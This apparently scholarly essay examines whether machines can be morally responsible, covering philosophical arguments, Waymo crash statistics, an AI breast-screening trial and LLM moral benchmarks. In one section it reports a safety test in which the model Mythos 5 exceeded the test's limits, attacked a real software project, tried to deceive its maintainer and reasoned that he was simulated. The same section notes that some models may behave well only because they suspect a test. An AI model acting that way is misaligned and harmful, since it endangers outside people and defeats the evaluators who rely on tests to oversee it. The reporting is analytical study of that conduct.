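Causal control depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose the ship represents another vessel ahead and turns. The representation made the difference if the ship would not have turned without it, and would still have turned with it in slightly different rain or light. In that case, List would say that the ship controlled the turn, even though voltages in its circuits carried it out.

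List excludes thermostats and simple chess programs because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. A thermostat might otherwise seem to pass these tests, since it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and acts accordingly. List would ascribe free will to a system only where treating it as an agent is clearly the better explanation. But he doesn't say how to measure how much better the explanation must be, so two careful people could disagree about the same ship.

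Passing List's tests would not be enough to make a machine morally responsible. List thinks great apes probably have free will in his sense but largely lack moral cognition, the ability to think in moral terms. His tests therefore address only the control condition, and a separate argument is needed to show that a machine can make moral judgements.

### Whether a responsible agent has to feel

Véliz thinks nothing can make moral judgements without being able to feel. Her argument adapts the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no conscious experience. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect the weak, or insult and betray people, without feeling pleasure, guilt or sympathy. Véliz thinks algorithms are already rather like moral zombies in the few tasks where they replace us.

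Suppose a moral zombie is standing on your foot and moves when you tell it that this hurts. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, because it has never felt pain and has no idea what you are complaining about. On her view, an agent can respond to a reason only if the reason matters to it, and nothing matters to something that cannot feel. The "values" of such a machine are just a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each item. She follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally.

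She also thinks rules are a poor substitute for feeling. An engineer might program a robot never to make people cry, as a rough way of preventing suffering. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The engineer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the robot would still go wrong in the next case nobody had thought of.

Semler imagines a robot with everything a moral agent needs except conscious experience. She argues that it could still act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why actions are wrong. Beliefs and desires can guide what someone does without feeling like anything. For example, a traveller packs a passport because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything.

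Pain is the hardest case for Semler, because it matters so much to morality and because being in pain is an experience. She replies that we also think about pain from the outside whenever someone else is hurt. An agent that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She thinks this would be enough for the agent to know its obligations.

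Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. They also go beyond following a list of rules, so Véliz's point about the vaccinations does not show that an unfeeling machine must lack them.

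Véliz thinks we need some experience of pleasure and pain to start from, but we need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler answers that this experience helps less than we might think. We know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we have no idea what its suffering is like, and having been sad does not by itself enable someone to understand depression.

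The trouble with these examples is that everybody in them has felt something. Semler admits this, and also that no known being has moral understanding without any experience, so her claim is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents must explain why feeling is necessary.

Véliz cites as evidence people with psychopathy, who can be highly intelligent and still fail to appreciate morality. But they can feel pleasure and pain, so a complete lack of feeling cannot explain this failure. At most, their case suggests that a moral agent needs moral emotions such as guilt and sympathy. Semler adds that people with psychopathy often have other difficulties in governing their behaviour, which might explain the failure instead.

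Others besides Semler reject the need for experience. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, argue that consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility but not necessary for it. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, explains Neil Levy's view that access consciousness is what matters. Information is conscious in this sense if it is available to the various systems that an agent uses to deliberate and act. Access consciousness is a matter of how information moves around, so a machine could in principle have it.

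Whether Semler's argument succeeds depends on which theory of responsibility we use. If responsibility rests on recognising and acting on moral reasons, as it does for Fischer and Ravizza, she has a good case that experience is only one way of doing so. She accepts that she will not convince people who give emotions a central place, among whom she counts P. F. Strawson. If the goodwill we demand from one another must involve feeling, her robot cannot have it, however well it behaves.

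### Doing wrong without being to blame

Floridi and Sanders argued that something can be a moral agent without being responsible for what it does. Their example was Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. They thought he was the source of an evil but not responsible for it. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, finds this a poor example, because Oedipus was presumably capable of being responsible and only lacked the facts. But she agrees that there could be agents who do wrong and are never to blame for it.

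She therefore distinguishes two types of moral agent. A "deontic" agent can act wrongly, which requires that it can act intentionally and has some moral concepts. A "responsible" agent can also be to blame for acting wrongly, which requires that it can respond to moral reasons and understands how they fit together.

Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* belongs only to the deontic type. He has a serious cognitive impairment, and he kills animals and eventually a woman without meaning to. He has some idea that he has done wrong, and it seems right to say he has, but he doesn't understand enough for us to blame him. Semler thinks many children, and perhaps people with psychopathy, are in the same position.

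One objection is that these people are just less responsible. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, but that an action either is or isn't the sort of thing that can be right or wrong. She accepts that the line will be hard to draw in some cases. Children acquire moral concepts gradually, so there will presumably be a stage when we cannot say whether a child's actions can be right or wrong.

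Semler's lower standard is still much higher than Floridi and Sanders's. By Semler's standard, a patch of ice that makes someone fall does nothing wrong because it doesn't act, and a lion that kills a gazelle does nothing wrong because it has no moral concepts. A collision-avoidance system with no concept of wrongness likewise does nothing wrong when it sinks a fishing boat, although its owner may have done wrong by sending it out with dirty cameras.

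### Punishing something that cannot suffer

In *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper on autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow argued that we can hold someone responsible only if we can punish or reward them. Something counts as punishment only if it can make its target suffer in some way. We could switch a weapon off, take it apart or reprogram it, but it would not suffer, so he concluded that we cannot hold it responsible.

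Véliz agrees, and calls the punishment of robots "mere staging". Locking a robot in a cell would punish it only if it valued freedom. Punishing a machine might also benefit its owner, if it drew attention away from the owner.

Tollon argues that a machine could be responsible whether or not it was "punishable". There are good reasons to separate responsibility from punishability. We blame murderers who died before anyone could catch them. Sparrow could say that they were still the kind of being that can suffer, but companies are a harder case for him. A court can fine a company, but the company feels nothing. If the fine counts as punishment only because shareholders and employees suffer, it falls on people who may have done nothing wrong.

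Semler's zombie example also shows that much of our practice of holding wrongdoers responsible could continue without suffering. Semler suggests that, after harming someone, the zombie could give its reasons, explain why it was wrong and offer compensation. In Shoemaker's terms, it would be answerable, since people could fairly ask it to justify itself. It could not suffer for what it did, which matters to people who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Sparrow's argument is therefore fairly strong against full accountability, including resentment and harsh treatment, but weaker against other kinds of responsibility.

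A machine that met Sparrow's requirement by being able to suffer would also be a moral patient, so it might be wrong to send it into danger in a person's place.

### Designers as manipulators

Beth may not be responsible for acting on the values that neuroscientists secretly installed in her. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that every designed machine is in a similar position. It may choose its actions, but its designers have already determined the beliefs and desires behind those choices. He thinks this excuses the machine, as covert manipulation would excuse a person.

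Founders also design companies, usually to make a profit. Courtenage thinks companies can still be responsible, because they make choices through human members who are free agents. A machine has no such members. The one exception he allows is a "weak" design, which might specify so little that the machine would have enough freedom to be responsible.

It is unclear whether machine learning fits the exception. Engineers do not write a trained system's beliefs one by one, and its behaviour can surprise them, but they choose the data and decide which results to reward. We did not choose our own starting point either, since evolution gave us our basic desires and our parents shaped them. Courtenage could reply that evolution intends nothing, and that parents usually leave a child room to reject their values. That reply makes the difference between a child and a machine a matter of degree, as his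 exception already implies.

The argument will also persuade only those who think an agent's history matters. On McKenna's harder line, Beth could be as responsible as anyone else, and so could a machine with her abilities.

Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, puts less weight on where a machine's aims came from than on what the machine can do about them. She requires "reflexive autonomy", meaning the machine can evaluate and revise the programming that guides it, and act for reasons of its own. Until it can do that, its plans belong to its engineers and operators. The Phalanx, a naval defence system, can find, track and fire on targets without human intervention, but it cannot evaluate whether it should. Erskine does not require consciousness, because she thinks states and companies are moral agents without it. She concludes that current machines do not meet her requirement, and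 takes no position on whether a future machine could.

Taken literally, the test rules out people as well, since nobody can rewrite their own neurons. It is more plausible as a requirement that an agent can reconsider its aims and principles. A program that adjusts its own code to hit a fixed target more often would fail this version, even though it revises its programming. The test should not require the agent to revise its aims from a standpoint free of anyone else's influence, because people would fail that too, as Galen Strawson's Basic Argument shows.

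A machine that met these conditions might also be less suitable for the job. For example, a shipowner has good reason not to want a collision-avoidance system that can reconsider whether to avoid collisions.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that large language models cannot be morally responsible because of how they produce text. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the text so far is "The captain should turn", and the model gives "back" a probability of 70 per cent and "left" 20 per cent, the program will pick "back" about seven times in ten.

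Keshet points out that this makes the output vary but does not make anyone its author. He thinks a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to a course of action and recognise the action as its own. Its thoughts must also be about things in a way that means something to the agent, which he calls "intrinsic intentionality". A thermometer that reads 22°C when the room is colder has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken, because only the people who read it take the number to be about the room. Keshet thinks that a language model's sentences, likewise, are about things only to the people who read them. He says the same of models that write out their reasoning first, since they produce each step in the same way as any other sentence.

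Keshet is right that picking at random is not choosing, but randomness matters very little to his argument. Operators can set the program to take the most probable token every time, which removes chance, and he would not say that the model had then started to choose. Also, chance at each step does not mean that chance decides the whole response. If a model refused the same request a hundred times, wording it differently each time, only the wording would be due to chance.

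The argument that a language model makes no choices because it only carries out a statistical process would also rule out choice in people. Neurons fire when their inputs are strong enough, with some random variation, and a complete record of the firings in my brain while I decided to keep a promise would not include the promise. List makes the general point that a correct description of an agent's parts does not make a description of the whole agent false.

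Keshet accepts that physical processes may produce intrinsic intentionality, and says that free will does not depend on indeterminism. If he is right on both points, the way a model picks tokens cannot settle whether it chooses, and he needs separate evidence that models lack something people have.

He offers two kinds of reason. The first is that a model trained only on text knows words only through their relations to other words, and that models which also process images or sound still rely too heavily on text. This may be true of many chatbots, but it is less convincing for a system that steers a ship and sees the results through its cameras. The second is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent too, but we can usually get them to take back one of the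 claims or explain the difference. If models cannot do this, that is a good reason to deny that they have commitments, though a later model might learn to do it.

### All machines or only present ones

None of these arguments rules out every possible machine without a further claim about what machines can be like. Véliz comes closest. She thinks that nothing without feelings can be a moral agent, and suggests that perhaps only beings with biological bodies can feel. If that suggestion is false, her argument does not rule out a machine that can feel.

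| Argument | What it rules out, if sound | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson on intentions | Machines whose purposes all come from designers and users | A machine with intentions of its own |
| Véliz on feeling | Machines that cannot feel | A machine that feels pleasure and pain |
| Sparrow on punishment | Machines that cannot suffer | A machine that can suffer |
| Courtenage on design | Machines whose designers fix their beliefs and desires | A machine with a weak enough design |
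| Erskine on reflexive autonomy | Machines that cannot revise their own aims, including those of 2024 | A machine that can reflect on its aims and change them |
| Keshet on sampling | Language models and similar systems | Another kind of machine, or a model that can make commitments |
| Semler on mental states and moral competence | The AI systems of January 2025 | A system with beliefs, intentions and moral understanding |

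The case against present machines is stronger, and it does not depend on whether they are conscious. In January 2025, Semler concluded that large language models and systems that learn by trial and error were neither deontic nor responsible moral agents. She argued that they could not act intentionally because neither their patterns of behaviour nor their internal representations amounted to beliefs, desires or intentions. Even if they could act intentionally, she thought, they had only minimal amounts of the moral competence required. She noted that language models could distinguish breaches of moral rules from breaches of mere convention, but attributed this to statistical patterns in what they had learned.

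List and Semler both ask whether it helps to explain a system in terms of beliefs and goals, and List is more optimistic that it does. He thinks there are good reasons to treat many AI systems as agents, though he does not try to settle whether any of them has free will. The disagreement is partly about evidence, so it could be resolved differently for different systems.

More recent work also gives reason to doubt that present language models meet the conditions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several failures of moral competence. For example, a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one of its own. A morally appropriate answer is therefore weak evidence of moral judgement, which makes it hard to test models by their behaviour. These are failures of particular systems, and engineers may correct them, so anyone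 assessing a new machine should check for them rather than assume that a verdict from January 2025 applies.

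## Measuring how well machines protect people and handle moral choices

Even if no present machine can be morally responsible, a machine might still protect people better than the person it replaces. Those who want to entrust machines with safety often argue that the machines are more capable. This can mean that fewer people get hurt when the machine does the job, which we can check by counting injuries. It can also mean that the machine makes good moral judgements, which is much harder to check.

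### Injuries on city streets

By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, a company backed by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The company made this comparison itself, which is a reason for caution. But it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and US regulators require it to report every crash in which someone says they were hurt. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation.

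To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo's researchers started with police crash records and mileage figures for passenger vehicles in the areas where its taxis run. They left out freeways, where the taxis had driven too little for a comparison. They raised the human crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crowded districts have more crashes than quiet ones. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them and includes injuries to people outside the taxi.

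This method gives a rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Multiplying each rate by 271.3 million miles gives the number of crashes expected from human drivers and the number for Waymo, and subtracting the second from the first gives the difference.

| | Injury crashes per million miles | Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
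| Expected from average human drivers | 3.77 | about 1,023 |
| Remaining with Waymo | 0.67 | about 182 |
| Prevented | 3.10 | about 841 |

The figure of 841 prevented crashes is an estimate, and it is only as accurate as the human crash rate it is based on. Almost half of the crashes that did happen (88) were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, a type that Waymo's cars had only 48% less often than human drivers.

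Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles. We would then expect about 695 injury crashes from human drivers, and Waymo's cars would still have had 74% fewer.

San Francisco has a bigger effect on the overall 82% reduction. The human rate there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo's 82 million miles in the Bay Area account for more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, so driverless taxis may not prevent 82% of injury crashes in another city.

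Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund. The study covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results could be right, because the institute's study ended in 2024 and counted police-reportable crashes, presumably including many that hurt nobody.

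An average driver may also be the wrong comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and a passenger might otherwise have ridden with a sober taxi driver. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers or for taxi drivers, because nobody has published how many miles they drive. There is better evidence on whether Waymo's cars do well just because they are new. In a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re made with Waymo, Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

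In unusual situations, Waymo's cars can contact a human agent for more information about their surroundings. The safety record includes the effect of this help, so we cannot tell from it how safe the cars would be without it.

### Freeways and deaths

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions. The company then stopped freeway rides in all its other cities. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*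 (Potter) notes that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

These incidents could not have affected the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and counts injuries, and the cars at the construction site hit nothing. Still, a car that drives into a closed lane endangers anyone who might be working there, even if the lane is empty this time. The incidents do not show that Waymo's cars are worse than people on freeways, since human drivers also enter construction zones by mistake. The DMV objected that the cars kept entering them despite corrective measures, which is a reasonable worry whatever the average crash rate.

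Deaths are too rare for us to learn much about them from the 271.3 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. In recent years, about 1.2 people have died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, we would expect about 3.3 deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered. This is only a rough guide, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads as well as city streets.

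If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as the average American driver, we would expect about 3.3 deaths over this distance. The actual number would vary by luck, and the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for the number of rare events, gives about a 16% chance of one death or none. A single death would therefore be weak evidence that the cars were safer. Over ten times the distance, we would expect about 33 deaths, and a total of 15 would be hard to explain by luck.

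For this reason Waymo reports fatal crashes together with those that seriously injured someone. Its cars had about three such crashes, when we would expect about 58 from human drivers. Its researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what their software would have done. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that Waymo's cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. But reconstructing human drivers' crashes can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

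### A randomised trial in breast screening

Waymo's cars and the human drivers in the comparison did not drive in exactly the same conditions. For example, Waymo could not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. A randomised trial largely avoids this kind of problem because people are assigned to the machine at random.

In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

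*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that a later analysis found a larger difference, with 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women screened against 5.0. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily protect more women, because some cancers would never have caused harm. The panel thought the benefit was probably real, since most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. A more direct test is to count interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 12% fewer with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it might be due to chance.

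As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the software in the MASAI trial sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and it also gave the radiologists advice. A person therefore read every scan, and the hospitals entrusted the software only with deciding which women got a second reader. The trial is good evidence for entrusting it with that decision, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if the software read scans alone.

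### Moral answers that sound right

A good safety record does not make a machine a moral agent, since Waymo's cars could have such a record without representing any moral reasons. Researchers have mostly tested whether machines can make moral judgements by giving language models difficult cases and comparing their answers with people's.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. But an answer can seem expert because it is fluent and tactful, so perceived expertise is a better measure of how people react to the answers than of the judgement behind them.

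Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most tests are too easy. The scenarios already highlight what is morally relevant, and the tests ask mainly for a verdict. They also do too little to check whether a model notices that it needs more information. Kilov and colleagues therefore score five abilities:

- picking out the morally relevant features of a case
- deciding how much each one matters
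- connecting them to moral reasons
- reaching a coherent judgement
- noticing what information is missing

Zhu and Lazar describe the results as mixed. Under favourable conditions, models reasoned at a human level or better, but morally irrelevant details could change their judgements. Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that models meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of an intelligible pattern of reasons, because an agent whose decisions depended on such context would not meet it.

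A model's moral ratings can correlate closely with people's and still be biased. Suppose a model rated every action two points more harshly than people did on a ten-point scale. Its ratings would rise and fall with theirs, so the correlation would be perfect, but it would rate as wrong many actions that people find acceptable. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Grizzard and colleagues that found large, stable biases of this general kind despite high correlations.

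MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, compares language models' moral analysis with that of ethicists. For each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, professional philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. A language model then checked other models' answers against these lists. The best models covered about 60–75% of the philosophers' points.

Zhu and Lazar think this was unfair, because the philosophers were writing checklists while the models were writing ordinary answers, which aren't expected to mention everything relevant. So they asked the models to write checklists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, checklists by three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68–72% for the same models' ordinary answers. In a further comparison of the checklists, the philosophers had missed over twice as many of the models' points as the models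 had missed of theirs.

This is strong evidence that models know which considerations matter, but knowing them may not take much ability. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model whose ordinary answers scored only 54%, wrote checklists that covered 81% of the philosophers' points. So writing a good checklist may require little more than knowing what people usually say about such dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising those points into a sound answer takes a further ability.

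The marking may also have been biased, because GPT-5.4 helped to decide which points were missing from which checklist, and its own checklists came out furthest ahead of the philosophers'. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares this sort of marking to "having the students mark each other's homework". Zhu and Lazar counted a point as missing only if a separate measure of similarity also showed it was missing, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

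*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them for the right reasons. The main obstacle to telling the two apart is what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains that it is hard to know whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

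A model that gives good answers may still fail when the questions change, like a student who has memorised last year's answers. The University of Alabama at Birmingham gives organ transplants as an example of where we should want proof of competence before relying on a model. A hospital that let a model allocate organs would eventually give it a case unlike anything in its training data, and a patient's life might depend on the answer.

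Researchers have proposed several ways around the facsimile problem. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* changes morally irrelevant details of a case and checks whether the model still picks out the same moral features. A model that fails is probably not tracking those features, but one that passes might still be consistently wrong, as a consistent bigot would be.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) challenges the individual steps of a model's moral argument, on the theory that imitated reasoning should break down under specific questions. This is closer to how we would test a person. However, a model might be good at defending whatever it has already said, as many people are, and the paper acknowledges that good moral reasoning can be hard to tell from rhetoric.

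*Position* (2026) adds that most tests measure whether a model's answers reflect human values, and few measure whether it can apply a moral principle correctly in a particular case. Someone deciding whether to entrust a machine with patients or passengers needs the second kind of test at least as much as the first.

### Good answers and bad conduct

All these tests assess what a model writes when someone asks it a moral question. A model that answers well might still act badly while carrying out a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found an example in July 2026 while testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic.

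The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a real software project unrelated to the test and tried to deceive its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the attack did no real-world harm.

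During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as a fictional part of the test. Good grounds for this would have given it the kind of excuse Aristotle allowed, ignorance of the circumstances. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this excuse applied in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's own summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, so that nothing it did could reach the internet. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was part of the task.

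After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it went back to work, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, which reduced the attacks to three runs out of 25. The order therefore had a large effect on its behavior, while the facts that made the attack wrong had almost none. If that pattern is general, the model is better at following prohibitions than at responding to the reasons behind them.

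Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between recognising a reason and acting on it seems to fit this case only partly, because only 11–57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The other runs were more like the case of the babysitter who forgot about the child's allergy.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training models to complete tasks encourages it,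 but say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked even though they answered that the attack would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The experiments also covered only hacking, so they do not measure how often a model would ignore its own moral answers while treating a patient or steering a ship.

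In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or less. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

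Low attack rates are not always reassuring either. GPT-5.5 never tried to complete an attack, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for holding back, so it might have gone ahead if attacking had been easier. Anthropic's newer models also attacked rarely or never, and they usually gave the right sort of reason, that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. But they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become better behaved or just better at recognising a test. Waymo's crash figures avoid this difficulty because they come from real journeys, but a company can collect such figures only after putting the machine in charge of people's safety.

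## Why acting for moral reasons might matter even if the machine is safer

*Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, compares an imaginary soldier with an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. The soldier knows when it is right to attack an enemy, but is slow and makes mistakes in the field, and so picks someone it is wrong to attack 20% of the time. The weapon cannot use moral reasons, but picks a wrong target only 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would pick 200 wrong targets and the weapon 50. If each wrong choice kills one person, 150 more people die with the soldier than with the weapon, and anyone who would keep the soldier has to explain what justifies those deaths.

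In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that would apply even if the weapons worked very well. They thought most objections were about defects, such as poor sensors, that engineers might one day fix. They also preferred an objection that would not rule out driverless cars, which many people welcome. They offered one argument about rules and another about reasons.

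### Moral judgement without a rulebook

The argument about rules is that a machine follows its programmers' instructions, so it could exercise moral judgement only if someone could reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles. On this view, nobody can do that, so no machine can exercise moral judgement.

Several philosophers support the claim that no such list exists. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully we wrote a moral code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy thinks we make moral judgements by responding to the details of each case, without using general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in moral rules usually think applying them takes judgement. For example, soldiers must not attack someone who is surrendering, but no list of gestures covers every way a frightened person might try to surrender.

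The weaker premise is that a machine would need the list. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that programmers can instead have a machine work out its own principles from many sample cases. This reply has become much stronger since 2015, because language models' answers to a moral dilemma can now include most of the considerations that philosophers raise, although nobody gave the models a rule for each one.

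The argument about rules seems to rely on a different meaning of "code" in each premise. McDowell may be right that morality has no code in the sense of a set of principles that people can write down, but machines no longer need one of that kind. They do need a code in the broader sense of a procedure that a computer could carry out, since a trained model is still a set of instructions, made up of a great many numbers and the arithmetic that combines them. McDowell's argument does not show that a moral code of this broader kind is impossible, and for all we know, the human brain carries one out.

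Hubert Dreyfus, whom Purves and colleagues cite, would have said that no instructions can capture the intuitive knowledge people rely on. His claim is harder to believe now that computers can recognise faces, which people do without being able to say how.

Learned judgement can still fail in unfamiliar situations, and irrelevant emotional details can skew it. These are good reasons to test a machine thoroughly, but they are defects of particular systems, and Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that doesn't depend on such defects. In the comparison with the soldier, the weapon's 5% error rate already includes the errors these defects cause.

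### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues distinguish empirical mistakes, such as taking a farmer for a fighter, practical mistakes, such as firing too late, and moral mistakes. They accept that a machine might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than a person. They argue that even if its moral decisions were also as good as a person's, something would still be wrong, because the machine would not make those decisions for the right reasons.

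Purves and colleagues take this requirement from just war theory, the branch of ethics about when and how people may fight wars. Traditionally, a state that goes to war must have a just cause and fight because of it. They extend the requirement to individual soldiers, arguing that a soldier needs the right reasons for every decision to kill. They support this argument with examples of two imaginary soldiers.

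The racist soldier hates an ethnic group and has always wanted to kill its members. When a state populated mostly by that group invades his country, he joins the army and kills many of the invaders. He attacks only combatants and never uses excessive force, but he kills out of hatred.

The sociopathic soldier doesn't see the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason not to do it, though he feels no hatred and takes no pleasure in hurting people. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills many enemy soldiers without breaking the rules of war.

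Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even though neither kills anyone he should not. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath. They argue that an agent acts for a reason only if it has some attitude towards that reason, such as believing that it counts in favour of the action, and that machines have no such attitudes. List, who thinks we have good reason to treat many AI systems as agents, might disagree.

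The racist soldier is the more disturbing of the two, but he is less like a machine, because a machine bears no ill will. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference to argue that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right ones. On this view, a concern about reasons would favour human soldiers only if they were ideal.

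The sociopath is a better comparison, but our unease about him may have another source. In real life, we would expect a man indifferent to suffering to break the rules as soon as it suited him. He never does in the example, but it is hard to set that expectation aside. Purves and colleagues have a better reply when they turn to policy. We may have to accept that an army can't always keep sociopaths out, but it would be much worse to fill the ranks with them on purpose. A state that adopts autonomous weapons makes a similarly deliberate choice.

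Perhaps the right reasons can come from the person who sends the weapon. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, suggests that it may be enough for commanders to give orders with the right intention. Susanne Burri, a philosopher quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, thinks a weapon need not be able to deliberate about morality if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise that killing is permissible. Robillard similarly argues, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, that if the weapon is not a moral agent, the people who build and deploy it make the moral decisions.

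Purves and colleagues reply that an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet, chooses its target. The strength of this reply depends on how much choice the commander leaves to the weapon. If she sends it against a column of tanks in an empty desert, she has a moral reason that covers every attack it will make. But she cannot know whom it will attack in a city where the enemy wears no uniform, so her reasons cannot cover each attack in the same way.

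### An objection that others can outweigh

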